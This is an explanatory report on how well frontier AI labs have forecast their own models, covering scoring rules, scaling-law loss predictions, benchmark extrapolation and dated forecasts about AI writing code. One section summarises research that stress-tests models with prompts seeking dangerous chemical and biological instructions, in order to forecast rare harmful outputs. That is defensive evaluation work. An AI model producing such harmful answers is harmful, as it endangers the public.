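# How accurate frontier AI labs have been in predicting their own systems

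## What counts as a lab's prediction and how to score it

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They often predict how capable their next model will be, when their models will take over writing software, how people will misuse them, whether the safeguards will hold, and how soon researchers will solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. Governments, investors and the public have to plan around these predictions, but mostly can't check them in advance.

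Labs see their models months before anyone else does, so they might predict those models better than outsiders can. As of December 2026, many of the deadlines for their predictions have passed, so we can at least partly check whether they do. The result depends heavily on what counts as a prediction and what counts as correct.

### What insiders can see

An insider here is someone who works for the lab whose system the prediction is about. Everyone else is an outsider, including the staff of rival labs. Insiders can see unreleased models, internal test results, usage data, and the lab's plans for training runs and the computing power they require.

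The head start has varied widely. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck counts about seven months between the end of GPT-4's main training run and its release, and ten months for o1, the OpenAI model that made long written reasoning central to the field. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4, a figure that *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites as a precedent for secrecy. The gap was shorter for Anthropic's Mythos. The company published test results one month after its staff began using the model, but it acknowledged testing the model with early customers only after a data leak, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*.

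Some models are never released. In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding and other work. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company called it one of many exploratory versions that it trains but doesn't intend to release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) says that the public learns what a released system can do at about the time of launch, but has very little insight into systems that companies keep internal.

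Labs have access to more than their models. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, reviewed a risk report that Anthropic wrote in February 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the unpublished evidence behind Anthropic's conclusions: internal tests of AI research skill, monitoring for signs that research was accelerating, and a staff survey. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) includes incident reports among the things that regulators would need and that labs have commercial reasons to withhold. The boundary between labs and outsiders is a little blurred, because some outsiders get partial access. METR (2026) also reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and for that review it read an unredacted text that was not available to the public.

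Buck tried to estimate the value of a frontier lab's private information by comparing a job there, with access to that information, to a crystal ball that shows what a well-connected outsider will know *n* months from now. The two seemed equally useful at about 2.5 months, and lab employees whom Buck asked gave a similar median. This guess is about information that helps make AI go well, which is not quite the same as information that helps win forecasting contests. Buck professes little confidence in it, but it is still useful as a rough yardstick. A 2.5-month lead covers most of the time until an event three months away, but only about a tenth of the time until an event two years away. If the guess is roughly right, insiders should be clearly better than outsiders at predicting the next model and only slightly better at predicting the state of the world in 2028.

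Insider knowledge also has limits. Lab staff know their own company's secrets, but they have to wait to learn what a competitor has built, and a forecast three years out concerns models that nobody has trained yet. Many lab staff underestimated DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, and ChatGPT's reception surprised the people who had worked on it.

Incentives may also bias what a well-informed lab publishes. A lab has reason to publish its boldest forecast when it is raising money and its calmest when it is defending a release. This can distort the record even if nobody lies, because the company chooses which sincere opinion to publish.

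Buck expects the advantage to shrink in the near term, as competition pushes labs to release models quickly, and then to grow if one lab pulls ahead and no longer needs to release its models. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, half of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the question expected labs to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public release.

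### Forecasts, goals, warnings and estimates of the present

Much of what labs publish about the future is not a forecast. A forecast is a statement that something will happen by some date, with a stated or implied probability. A goal is an outcome the lab will try to bring about, whether or not it thinks it is likely to succeed. A warning is a statement that some harm is possible, often made so that people will prevent it. The classic example is OpenAI's 2019 announcement of the text generator GPT-2. An estimate of the present is a claim about the current situation inside the lab.

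In this invented example, a lab's model answers customers' support requests. On 1 March the lab publishes one of the four sentences below. On 31 December the model is resolving 38% of requests.

| Wording on 1 March | Kind of statement | Verdict on 31 December |
|---|---|---|
| "There is a 70% chance that our model will resolve half of all support requests by 31 December." | Forecast | Did not come true, as should happen to three in ten forecasts at 70% |
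| "We aim to have our model resolve half of all support requests by 31 December." | Goal | Goal missed, but the lab made no forecast that could be wrong |
| "Our model could be resolving half of all support requests by 31 December, and thousands of people could lose their jobs." | Warning | Not refuted, since the lab asserted only a possibility |
| "Our model already resolves half of all support requests." | Estimate of the present | Depends on the lab's logs for 1 March; the December figure does not settle it |

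All four rows have the same subject, threshold and outcome, so a journalist could summarise any of them as "lab sees AI handling half of support requests".

Goals are hard to score. Few companies announce a date they think is hopeless, so a dated goal implies some probability of success, but outsiders can't tell how much. Scoring every goal as a forecast would make ambitious labs look overconfident, but if goals were never scored, a lab could avoid being tested by writing "we aim to".

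The record should include labs' estimates of the present as well as their forecasts, because labs base forecasts on these estimates and outsiders usually cannot check them. Insiders can also get them wrong. METR (2026) concluded that the staff survey in Anthropic's February report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, citing, among other reasons, the sample size, the framing of the questions, and its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

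### Resolution criteria, calibration and scores

Resolution criteria are the rules for deciding whether a forecast came true. The invented forecast above has a threshold and a deadline but is still ambiguous. Half of the requests could mean half by number or half by the staff time they used to take. A request could count as resolved when the customer closes the chat, or only if the customer does not come back within a week. Ideally, someone settles these questions before the outcome is known.

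Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. About 70% of the things a forecaster calls 70% likely should happen. Measuring calibration takes many forecasts, and well-calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be wet.

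A scoring rule rewards calibration and knowledge together. The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. In the notation of the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (fₜ − oₜ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, fₜ is the probability given to event t, and oₜ is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

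The squaring is there for a reason. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but announces q. The Brier score to expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster has no control over p(1 − p), and (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p, so forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule with this property strictly proper. Simpler rules often lack it. In an example from the *Scores FAQ* of the forecasting site Metaculus, a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to whatever happened. Someone predicting whether a fair die will land on six would then average 0.80 by announcing 5% and only 0.72 by announcing the honest 17%.

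The log score is also strictly proper. It is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

log score = log₂(probability given to the actual outcome)

The logarithmic score is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. Metaculus uses natural logarithms, but base 2 is convenient because it gives differences in bits. A forecaster who scores one bit higher than another on a question gave the actual outcome twice the probability.

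Here are five invented forecasts by a lab about its next model.

| Event | Probability | Happened? | Squared gap | Log score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release by June | 90% | Yes | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | −0.15 |
| Passes a named coding test | 80% | Yes | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 | −0.32 |
| Costs less to run than the old model | 70% | No | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 | −1.74 |
| Doubles the number of business customers | 60% | Yes | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 | −0.74 |
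| Somebody defeats its safeguards within a month | 20% | No | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 | −0.32 |
| Average | | | 0.148 | −0.65 |

The lab beats the 50% forecaster on both measures, where the 50% forecaster scores 0.25 and −1 bit. Its lead over all five questions totals about 1.7 bits, so it gave these outcomes 3.3 times the probability that the 50% forecaster did. Its probabilities add up to 3.2 expected events, and three occurred, so it also looks well calibrated.

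If the lab says 99% on running costs instead of 70%, its Brier score rises to 0.246, still slightly better than coin-flipping, but its log score drops to −1.64, far worse than coin-flipping. The two rules disagree because the log score has no lower limit. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity. Neither rule is the correct one, but the log score suits cases where false certainty does the most harm, as it often does in safety.

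Five forecasts are also far too few to show how skilled a lab is. If running costs had gone the other way, the lab's original Brier score would have been 0.068, less than half of what it got, with no change in its skill. Over a few questions, an overconfident forecaster can look skilled by luck. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* describes how its author beat the crowd on a dozen questions, partly by saying about 20% where the crowd said 40%, and acknowledges that it was lucky none of those events happened.

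A score also needs a baseline. Most striking events do not happen in any given year, so a forecaster who always predicts that nothing unusual will happen will score well without telling anyone anything useful. The useful baseline for lab insiders is the score of outsiders who answered the same question at about the same time.

### Four traps in the record

Labs seldom attach numbers to their forecasts. They write "may", "could" and "we expect", leaving readers to guess the probability. *Words of Estimative Probability*, by the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent, shows how much people can differ over what such words mean. In March 1951, Kent and his colleagues agreed to describe an attack on Yugoslavia that year as "a serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but he later found that his colleagues had meant anything from 20% to 80%.

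Surveys have since measured the probabilities people attach to the words that labs favour. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. The analysts most often read "will" as 100%, "expect" as 80% and "may" as 50%. They broadly agreed on "will", but fewer than two-thirds came within ten points of 80% for "expect". In 2026 the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski released the results of a much larger online quiz, which he describes in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*. In *Tidy Tuesday*, Thimons (2026) used those data to compute a median of 40% for "may happen", with the middle 80% of the 5,174 respondents between 20% and 60%. Wark's respondents also disagreed about whether "next few years" ends after three years, four or five.

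Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* quotes OpenAI as writing that "we expect" AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and that it is "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. If "we expect" is read as 80%, a failed prediction gets a Brier score of 0.64, but if it is read as 60%, the score is 0.36 (lower is better). A lab that writes "may" about everything can hardly score badly. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, has said that "vague verbiage gives you political safety" (quoted from the *Harvard Business Review* in BoffoSocko's *If You Say Something Is “Likely”*). Some vague wording surely reflects honest uncertainty, but it is scored the same way.

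Vague wording also lets a judge choose the criteria after the event. Taylor marked the forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would soon write 90% of code as false "in the relevant sense", and ruled out the number of lines as a measure. That may well be right, but Taylor made the decision after the deadline, and a more lenient judge could have chosen differently. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, follows a better practice. It gives each prediction a named event, a threshold and a deadline, never edits the wording, and publishes a reason with every verdict. The grading still involves judgment, and the forecasters do it themselves. They graded two of their ten forecasts from 2025 as hits, three as misses and five as partly right, which is a success rate of 20% if only full hits count and 45% if partial ones earn half credit.

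Warnings bring a different problem, because a good warning can prevent the harm it names. Suppose a lab believes that a new model has a 30% chance of causing a serious incident if nobody does anything, and a 2% chance if the lab adds filters and restricts access. Suppose also that it is 90% sure that a public warning will lead to those precautions. Then its actual forecast of an incident is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%

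Suppose a lab warns of a 30% chance of an incident if it takes no precautions, and journalists put only the 30% in the headline. If the lab takes precautions and no incident follows, critics will call the warning false and the lab will credit its precautions. The outcome alone cannot show who is right. Better evidence comes from cases without those precautions, such as when a rival releases a similar model, somebody steals the model, or the lab later drops the restrictions. If harm does not follow there either, the warning looks exaggerated. If no such case arises, the warning stays untested and should not count for or against the lab. Labs can also make some forecasts come true, for example by releasing a model by June because they predicted they would, even if it isn't ready.

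The last problem is selection bias, because a lab's published predictions are not a random sample of what its people believed. Suppose that ten researchers give an event an average chance of 40%, and that the two who give interviews both think it 80% likely. If the event does not happen, the public record will make the lab look overconfident, even though its researchers on average thought the event unlikely. Taylor calls the yearly collection a convenience sample and notes that people who make notable predictions about the near future tend to be those who expect a lot from AI. This applies to outsiders too, so a comparison between famous insiders and famous outsiders may mostly measure who becomes famous. The bias can also run towards caution, since lawyers and press officers cut things. The public record can show how reliable a lab's statements were, but it is harder to know how well its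 staff could have predicted in private.

### Rules for the verdicts

Each forecast in the following sections is judged from the lab's own words and their publication date, first on a plain reading and then on a charitable one. The plain reading is what an ordinary reader would have understood on that date. The charitable reading is the most favourable meaning the words allow, usually one with a narrower measure or a looser deadline. If a forecast is true only on the charitable reading, the verdict gives both results and does not average them.

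A forecast whose deadline falls after 5 December 2026 stays open, however likely or unlikely the event now looks. A forecast that came true late is a miss, because planners mostly need the date from a lab, and anyone can be right about the direction of AI by waiting long enough. This rule can seem harsh. In 2023 the State of AI Report predicted that some group would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. The report graded that prediction wrong a year later, and it came true after that.

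This report starts with numbers that labs extrapolated from smaller models and later measured, because these are the easiest predictions to score. It then covers dated forecasts about coding and general capability, fears of misuse, warnings that a model would soon cross a danger threshold, and expectations about safeguards. It uses OpenAI's four-year goal for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to consider how to treat goals when scoring predictions, and staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their own work to check how well insiders know the present. The direct comparison with outside forecasters comes last because it needs questions that both groups answered.

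## Statistical extrapolation from smaller models and smaller tests

The easiest lab predictions to score are about loss, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text. The model reads text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". An evaluator gives the model the first three words and takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to "chocolate". The loss, also known as cross-entropy or log-perplexity, is the average of these values over all the tokens in a test text. It is the log score with its sign reversed and a different base, so lower is better. At a loss of 0.7, the model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct token is about 50%.

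### How small runs predict a large one

Pretraining, the first stage of training, consists of lowering the loss on an enormous amount of text. Loss falls smoothly as a lab spends more compute, meaning more arithmetic, on this stage. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the usual curve, known as a scaling law:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as C grows. The constant c is the loss that would remain with any amount of compute, because text can't be predicted perfectly. A lab trains several small models by the same method as the planned large one and measures their loss on the same text, which must not be in the training data. It then finds the values of a, b and c that best fit these results and puts the large run's compute into the formula to predict its loss.

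In this invented example, a lab has trained three small models.

| Compute, as a share of the large run | Loss | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000,000 | 1.75 | |
| 1/100,000 | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 1/10,000 | 1.30 | 0.20 |

The second drop is 0.8 times the first. If the equation holds, each further tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.8 times the previous drop. The large run is four tenfold increases away, so the next predicted drops are 0.16, 0.128, 0.102 and 0.082. They total 0.47, which gives a predicted loss of about 0.83 for the large run. The fitted curve is L(C) = 0.33C^(−0.097) + 0.5, with C set to 1 for the large run.

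Extrapolating to a larger model magnifies small errors. If the lab had measured 1.31 instead of 1.30 on its third model, the same calculation would have given a forecast of 0.91. If it had left out the constant c and drawn a pure power law through the last two points, it would have predicted 0.73. Real labs fit more than three runs, which averages out some of the noise, but they still must assume that the curve keeps its shape over a range where they have no data.

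### GPT-4 and Llama 3

OpenAI appears to have predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately from models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute. It made the prediction shortly after the training run started and used no partial results from it. It measured the loss on text from its own codebase. The technical report shows the final loss almost exactly on the predicted curve, but gives no numerical error or range of uncertainty.

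OpenAI also used models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute to predict GPT-4's coding ability on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before training ended. The report plots only the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. It says the predictions for the other five groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

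OpenAI successfully predicted a narrow measure of GPT-4's coding ability, the average logarithm of its pass rate. If a model solves one problem on 90% of attempts and another on 10%, its ordinary pass rate is 50%, but averaging the logarithms gives the equivalent of 30%. The method also can't be used on problems that the small models never solve, which are where a new ability would appear.

The same report includes a trend that reversed. In the Hindsight Neglect task, a model judges whether a bet was sensible in cases where the outcome suggests the wrong answer. Earlier models had done worse on it as they got larger. That trend suggested GPT-4 would do badly, but it did well. OpenAI gave this as an example of a capability that remains hard to predict, and did not say that it had foreseen the reversal.

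Meta predicted a benchmark score indirectly, in two steps, for its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It used training compute to predict the probability the model would give to the correct answers, then used that probability to predict the share of questions the model would get right. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) describes this approach as typical of current work. Meta fitted the first step on small models and added its older, larger Llama 2 models for the second, since small models score little better than chance. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the forecast for ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, extrapolated across four orders of magnitude in compute and was only slightly too low.

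### Why abilities are harder to predict than loss

In 2022, before either of those models came out, Anthropic's *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* had already argued that a developer can predict fairly precisely how much a larger model's loss will improve and still not know what the model will be able to do. In one of its examples, the version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters got about 8% of three-digit addition problems right, and the version with 175 billion got about 80%.

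Loss can improve smoothly while test scores jump, partly because loss is an average over a vast number of tokens, so sudden gains on a few of them hardly affect it. Scoring methods also contribute. If a task takes ten steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 60% of the time will finish 0.6% of its attempts. At 80% per step it finishes 11%, and at 95% it finishes 60%. Steady improvement in the underlying skill therefore looks like a sudden jump in the test score. A measure that gives partial credit, such as the share of correct steps, would show the improvement earlier. That doesn't always work, and *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites research on jumps that remain whatever the measure.

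*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) finds that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict partly because they depend on the probability that a model gives to wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 30% and one wrong answer 35%. A larger model might raise these to 36% and 40%, which lowers the loss on the correct answer but still gets the question wrong. To predict the score, a forecaster also has to know how the probabilities of the wrong answers will change.

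A model can have lower loss than another and still be less accurate on a test, because loss depends on how confident the model is and the test counts only its top answer. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the model with lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one.

### How often benchmark extrapolation works

Lourie and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study of 46 common language tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, was too noisy to extrapolate, or had no trend. The pattern also depended on the experimental set-up. On one test of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another that used partly different models and question formats.

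*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* reports a more optimistic result: accuracy on several popular benchmarks can be predicted directly from training compute, without the intermediate step that Meta used. The two results are compatible, because a forecaster who trains all the models by one recipe and chooses well-behaved benchmarks should do much better than one who uses 46 tasks without selecting them for predictability. Frontier labs control their recipes, so the 39% figure probably understates how well they can predict results on a familiar test, but it is a reason for caution about forecasts of abilities that weren't chosen for their predictability.

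Newer methods have reduced the errors. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network on public models to extrapolate the accuracy curves of other models. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. This is an easier problem than OpenAI's because the network is given each model's accuracy so far. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) covers tests so hard that small models score near zero, which leaves nothing to extrapolate. It gives the models help, such as part of a worked solution, and measures how accuracy changes with the amount of help and the size of the model. It then uses these measurements to estimate how a larger model will do without help. Still, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce, and unreliable when they came from small models.

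### Predicting rare failures from small tests

Labs also use small tests to predict how a model will behave in widespread use. A lab might try a few thousand prompts before release, and then the public sends billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to predict failures too rare to show up in small tests.

A prompt that usually fails to produce a harmful answer may still produce one if it is tried many times. The method estimates the probability of a harmful answer for each test prompt, then uses the ten highest probabilities to extrapolate the highest probability in a larger set of prompts. Under its assumptions, the negative logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. Suppose, for example, that the worst prompt in 100 produces a harmful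 answer 0.01% of the time and the worst in 1,000 does so 0.1% of the time. The negative natural logarithm has gone from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 twice more gives 5.2 and 3.9, so the worst prompt in 10,000 should produce a harmful answer about 0.6% of the time and the worst in 100,000 about 2%.

The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used two Claude models and the pretrained-only versions of both. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when extrapolating from 900 prompts to 90,000.

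The new method's forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4, or a factor of about 250, for a simpler statistical method. If the 72% of forecasts that fell within one order of magnitude come from the same set as the 1.7 average, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The new method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, while the simpler one did so 72% of the time. This is an advantage because an underestimate could lead a lab to release a model it should have held back.

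However, Jones and colleagues only simulated the deployment. They drew the test prompts and the "deployment" prompts from the same machine-written collection, and their simulated attackers did not learn from failure, as real attackers do. Real users also ask things that no tester thought of. The result shows that a lab can extrapolate from a small number of prompts to a large number of the same kind, which leaves out much of what goes wrong after a release.

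### The dispute over perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs compare their models by perplexity, which is calculated from a model's loss, and use it to set shared safety standards. He argued that the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from training a very good predictor of data, and that other techniques mainly harness it. OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models, figures that labs almost never release.

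The published data show that even loss is hard to forecast for a given date. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A scaling law would not have predicted this acceleration by itself, because it predicts loss for a given amount of compute and a fixed training method, not when a lab will get more compute or find a better method.

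Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was the lead author of a 2020 paper that helped establish scaling laws. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply published on 4 December 2026, Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but objected to using it as the basis for a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward.

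Kaplan's best evidence came from OpenAI's models. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had a loss of about 0.90, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored 137, below o1 and o3. Kaplan concluded that loss tends to set a minimum for a model's abilities but not a maximum. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), pretraining strength barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so anyone who had based their expectations for GPT-5 on loss would have missed most of the progress.

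*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) measured the gap on 19 open-weight reasoning models. At the same perplexity, a model released a year later scored 6.9 points higher on the index. The best open models were gaining 13.3 points a year, so about half of that progress came without any improvement in perplexity. But perplexity and release date together explained 90% of the variation in scores. Perplexity is clearly informative about ability, but it would be much less useful without the release date.

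Comparing labs is harder still, because they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, which makes its loss per token look lower. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100, a model that splits it into 100 tokens scores 1.0 per token and one that splits it into 125 scores 0.8. Labs can correct for this. The choice of test text may also matter, since OpenAI used code and newer models train more heavily on code. Lourie and colleagues found that changing the test text could change which training data looked better, but in Ivanov's data the choice between code and web text made little difference.

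In his post, Pachocki also forecasts "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". Because he specifies a level of loss but no particular ability, almost any impressive result would confirm the forecast. As OpenAI's chief scientist, he had the most complete data available on these models, yet he could predict their loss much more precisely than their capabilities.

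### What outsiders could check

Labs have a large advantage over outsiders here. To forecast GPT-4's loss, an outsider would have needed OpenAI's small models, its private test text and the size of the planned run. Outsiders often misjudge even the size of a run. According to Faisal, Anthropic disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, far below outside estimates. So the GPT-4 result is good evidence that insiders can predict loss, but weak evidence that they can predict how a model will help or harm its users.

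The evidence from OpenAI and Meta is good but incomplete. Both labs published their predictions together with the results, so readers cannot tell how many similar predictions failed and stayed private. Neither lab gave probabilities, so the predictions cannot be graded with a Brier or log score. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before large training runs began, and hoped other labs would do the same. Publishing those predictions before the runs finished would let outsiders count the failed ones too.

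## Announced dates for automating coding and AI research

Between January 2025 and January 2026, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta gave at least six dates by which AI would take over the work of programmers or AI researchers. Four of those six dates had passed by 5 December 2026.

### The 90% forecast

Amodei made the best-known of these forecasts in March 2025, in an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He said he thought AI would be writing 90% of the code "in three to six months", and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it writes essentially all of it. He expected that people would still have to specify what a program should do and make the overall design decisions. The deadlines were therefore September 2025 and March 2026.

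Amodei did not say whose code he meant. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, reported the forecast as 90% of all code produced, which is probably how most people understood it. A photo caption in the same article omitted Amodei's "may" and reported him as saying that AI will be writing all code in a year.

If Amodei meant all code, he was badly wrong. After the six months, ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* compared the forecast with what large companies had disclosed. Google had put AI's share of its code at more than 25%, and Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella had guessed 20% to 30% for his company. Those figures were months old by September and had probably risen, but not to anywhere near 90%. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, cites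 a study published in *Science* in January 2026, which found that AI had written about 29% of Python functions from the United States on the code-sharing site GitHub, and a smaller share of those from elsewhere.

IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, publicly disagreed with Amodei in the same week as the forecast and expected a figure "more like 20-30%". His estimate was much closer for the industry as a whole, but it was also a fairly safe prediction, since Google had already passed 25% and Krishna gave no deadline.

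### What happened inside Anthropic

A more charitable reading counts only Anthropic's own code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, describes how Amodei adopted this reading himself. In September 2025 Amodei said that Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic, and that people had thought the forecast false because the company hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it works with. When Benioff asked whether the model was now writing 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was on many teams, but "not uniformly". Several news articles then reported the 90% figure as true of the whole company.

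Greenblatt concluded that it wasn't one. Using Amodei's remarks and private conversations with Anthropic staff, he estimated that Claude wrote about half of the lines that engineers merged into the company's shared codebase that autumn. The share was around 90% only for a minority of teams. If every useful line counted, including single-use scripts, the company-wide share would be closer to 90% than to 50%, but Greenblatt doubted that many listeners had understood "the code" that way.

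Outsiders can't check the estimate of one half, but it is consistent with Amodei narrowing his claim to "many teams" and with the range he gave in September, whose lower end is well below 90%.

One half by October was still a large increase. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude's share of merged code was in the low single digits in February 2025, when Anthropic launched its programming tool, Claude Code. A forecast that the share would stay there would have been more than 40 percentage points too low by October. Amodei foresaw a change that many people didn't, but he expected it too soon, and his forecast was about 40 points too high.

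Claude's share of the code written at Anthropic kept rising, but the reported figures differed. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that Claude had written all of his own code for more than two months and "pretty much 100%" of the code elsewhere in the company. A company spokesperson put the figure at 70% to 90%, as Nolan reported. In June Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged in May, fourteen months after the forecast, but The Decoder put "over 90%" in its headline about the same report. By August Anthropic was describing Claude's share as a "large majority" in its risk report, quoted in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

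Anthropic would probably have said so if it had passed 90% in May. If it had not passed 90%, Amodei's forecast was at least eight months too early, even for Anthropic's merged code. Greenblatt's revised range of December 2025 to June 2026, nine to fifteen months after the original forecast, may also have been slightly early.

In both autumn 2025 and January 2026, the numbers people gave informally were higher than the more careful estimates. Based on the first case, Greenblatt trusts precise statements in Anthropic's system cards, the technical documents that labs publish with their models, but gives little weight to Amodei's offhand remarks about the same subjects. He points out that Amodei had an incentive to imply that the forecast was right and that AI was progressing quickly.

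The twelve-month forecast should be judged differently because of the word "may". By March 2026 AI was not writing essentially all code, either across the industry or at Anthropic, though it was doing so for some individuals, including Cherny and an OpenAI researcher who posts under the name Roon. If "may" means 40%, the median in Thimons' analysis, the Brier score is 0.16. If it means 50%, as Wark's analysts most often read it, the score is 0.25. Amodei should get credit for the hedge, which many people left out when they repeated the forecast.

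### Why the share of lines is a poor measure

Even an accurate figure for the share of lines of code written by AI would not show how much of an engineer's work AI had taken over, because writing code is only part of the job. Suppose an engineer spends 40% of the week writing code and 60% deciding what to build, reviewing colleagues' work and finding out why things broke. If AI instantly writes 90% of the code, the same work takes 0.60 + 0.04 = 0.64 of a week, so the engineer can do about 1.6 times as much. If AI writes all of it, the engineer can still do only about 1.7 times as much. Checking the AI's code takes time, which lowers both figures.

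AI also makes it easy to write code that nobody would have bothered with before. An engineer who used to write 1,000 lines a week might still write them by hand and have an AI produce another 9,000 for charts and small internal tools. AI would then write 90% of the code, even though the engineer had handed over none of the original work. Those 9,000 lines would count towards Amodei's forecast under Greenblatt's rules, as long as they were the sort of thing a person at the company might have written. Staff at a lab may also use its tools to learn or test them, even where they don't save time.

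For reasons like these, Greenblatt guessed that AI writing 90% of the code would less than double engineers' productivity. A reader of the post was surprised, expecting at least a fourfold gain. The reader argued that good organisations check merged code carefully, so the gain could be small only if Anthropic had let its standards fall a lot. This is some reason to doubt that AI fills codebases with junk. But correct code can still have little value, and having AI write code doesn't reduce the time engineers spend in meetings.

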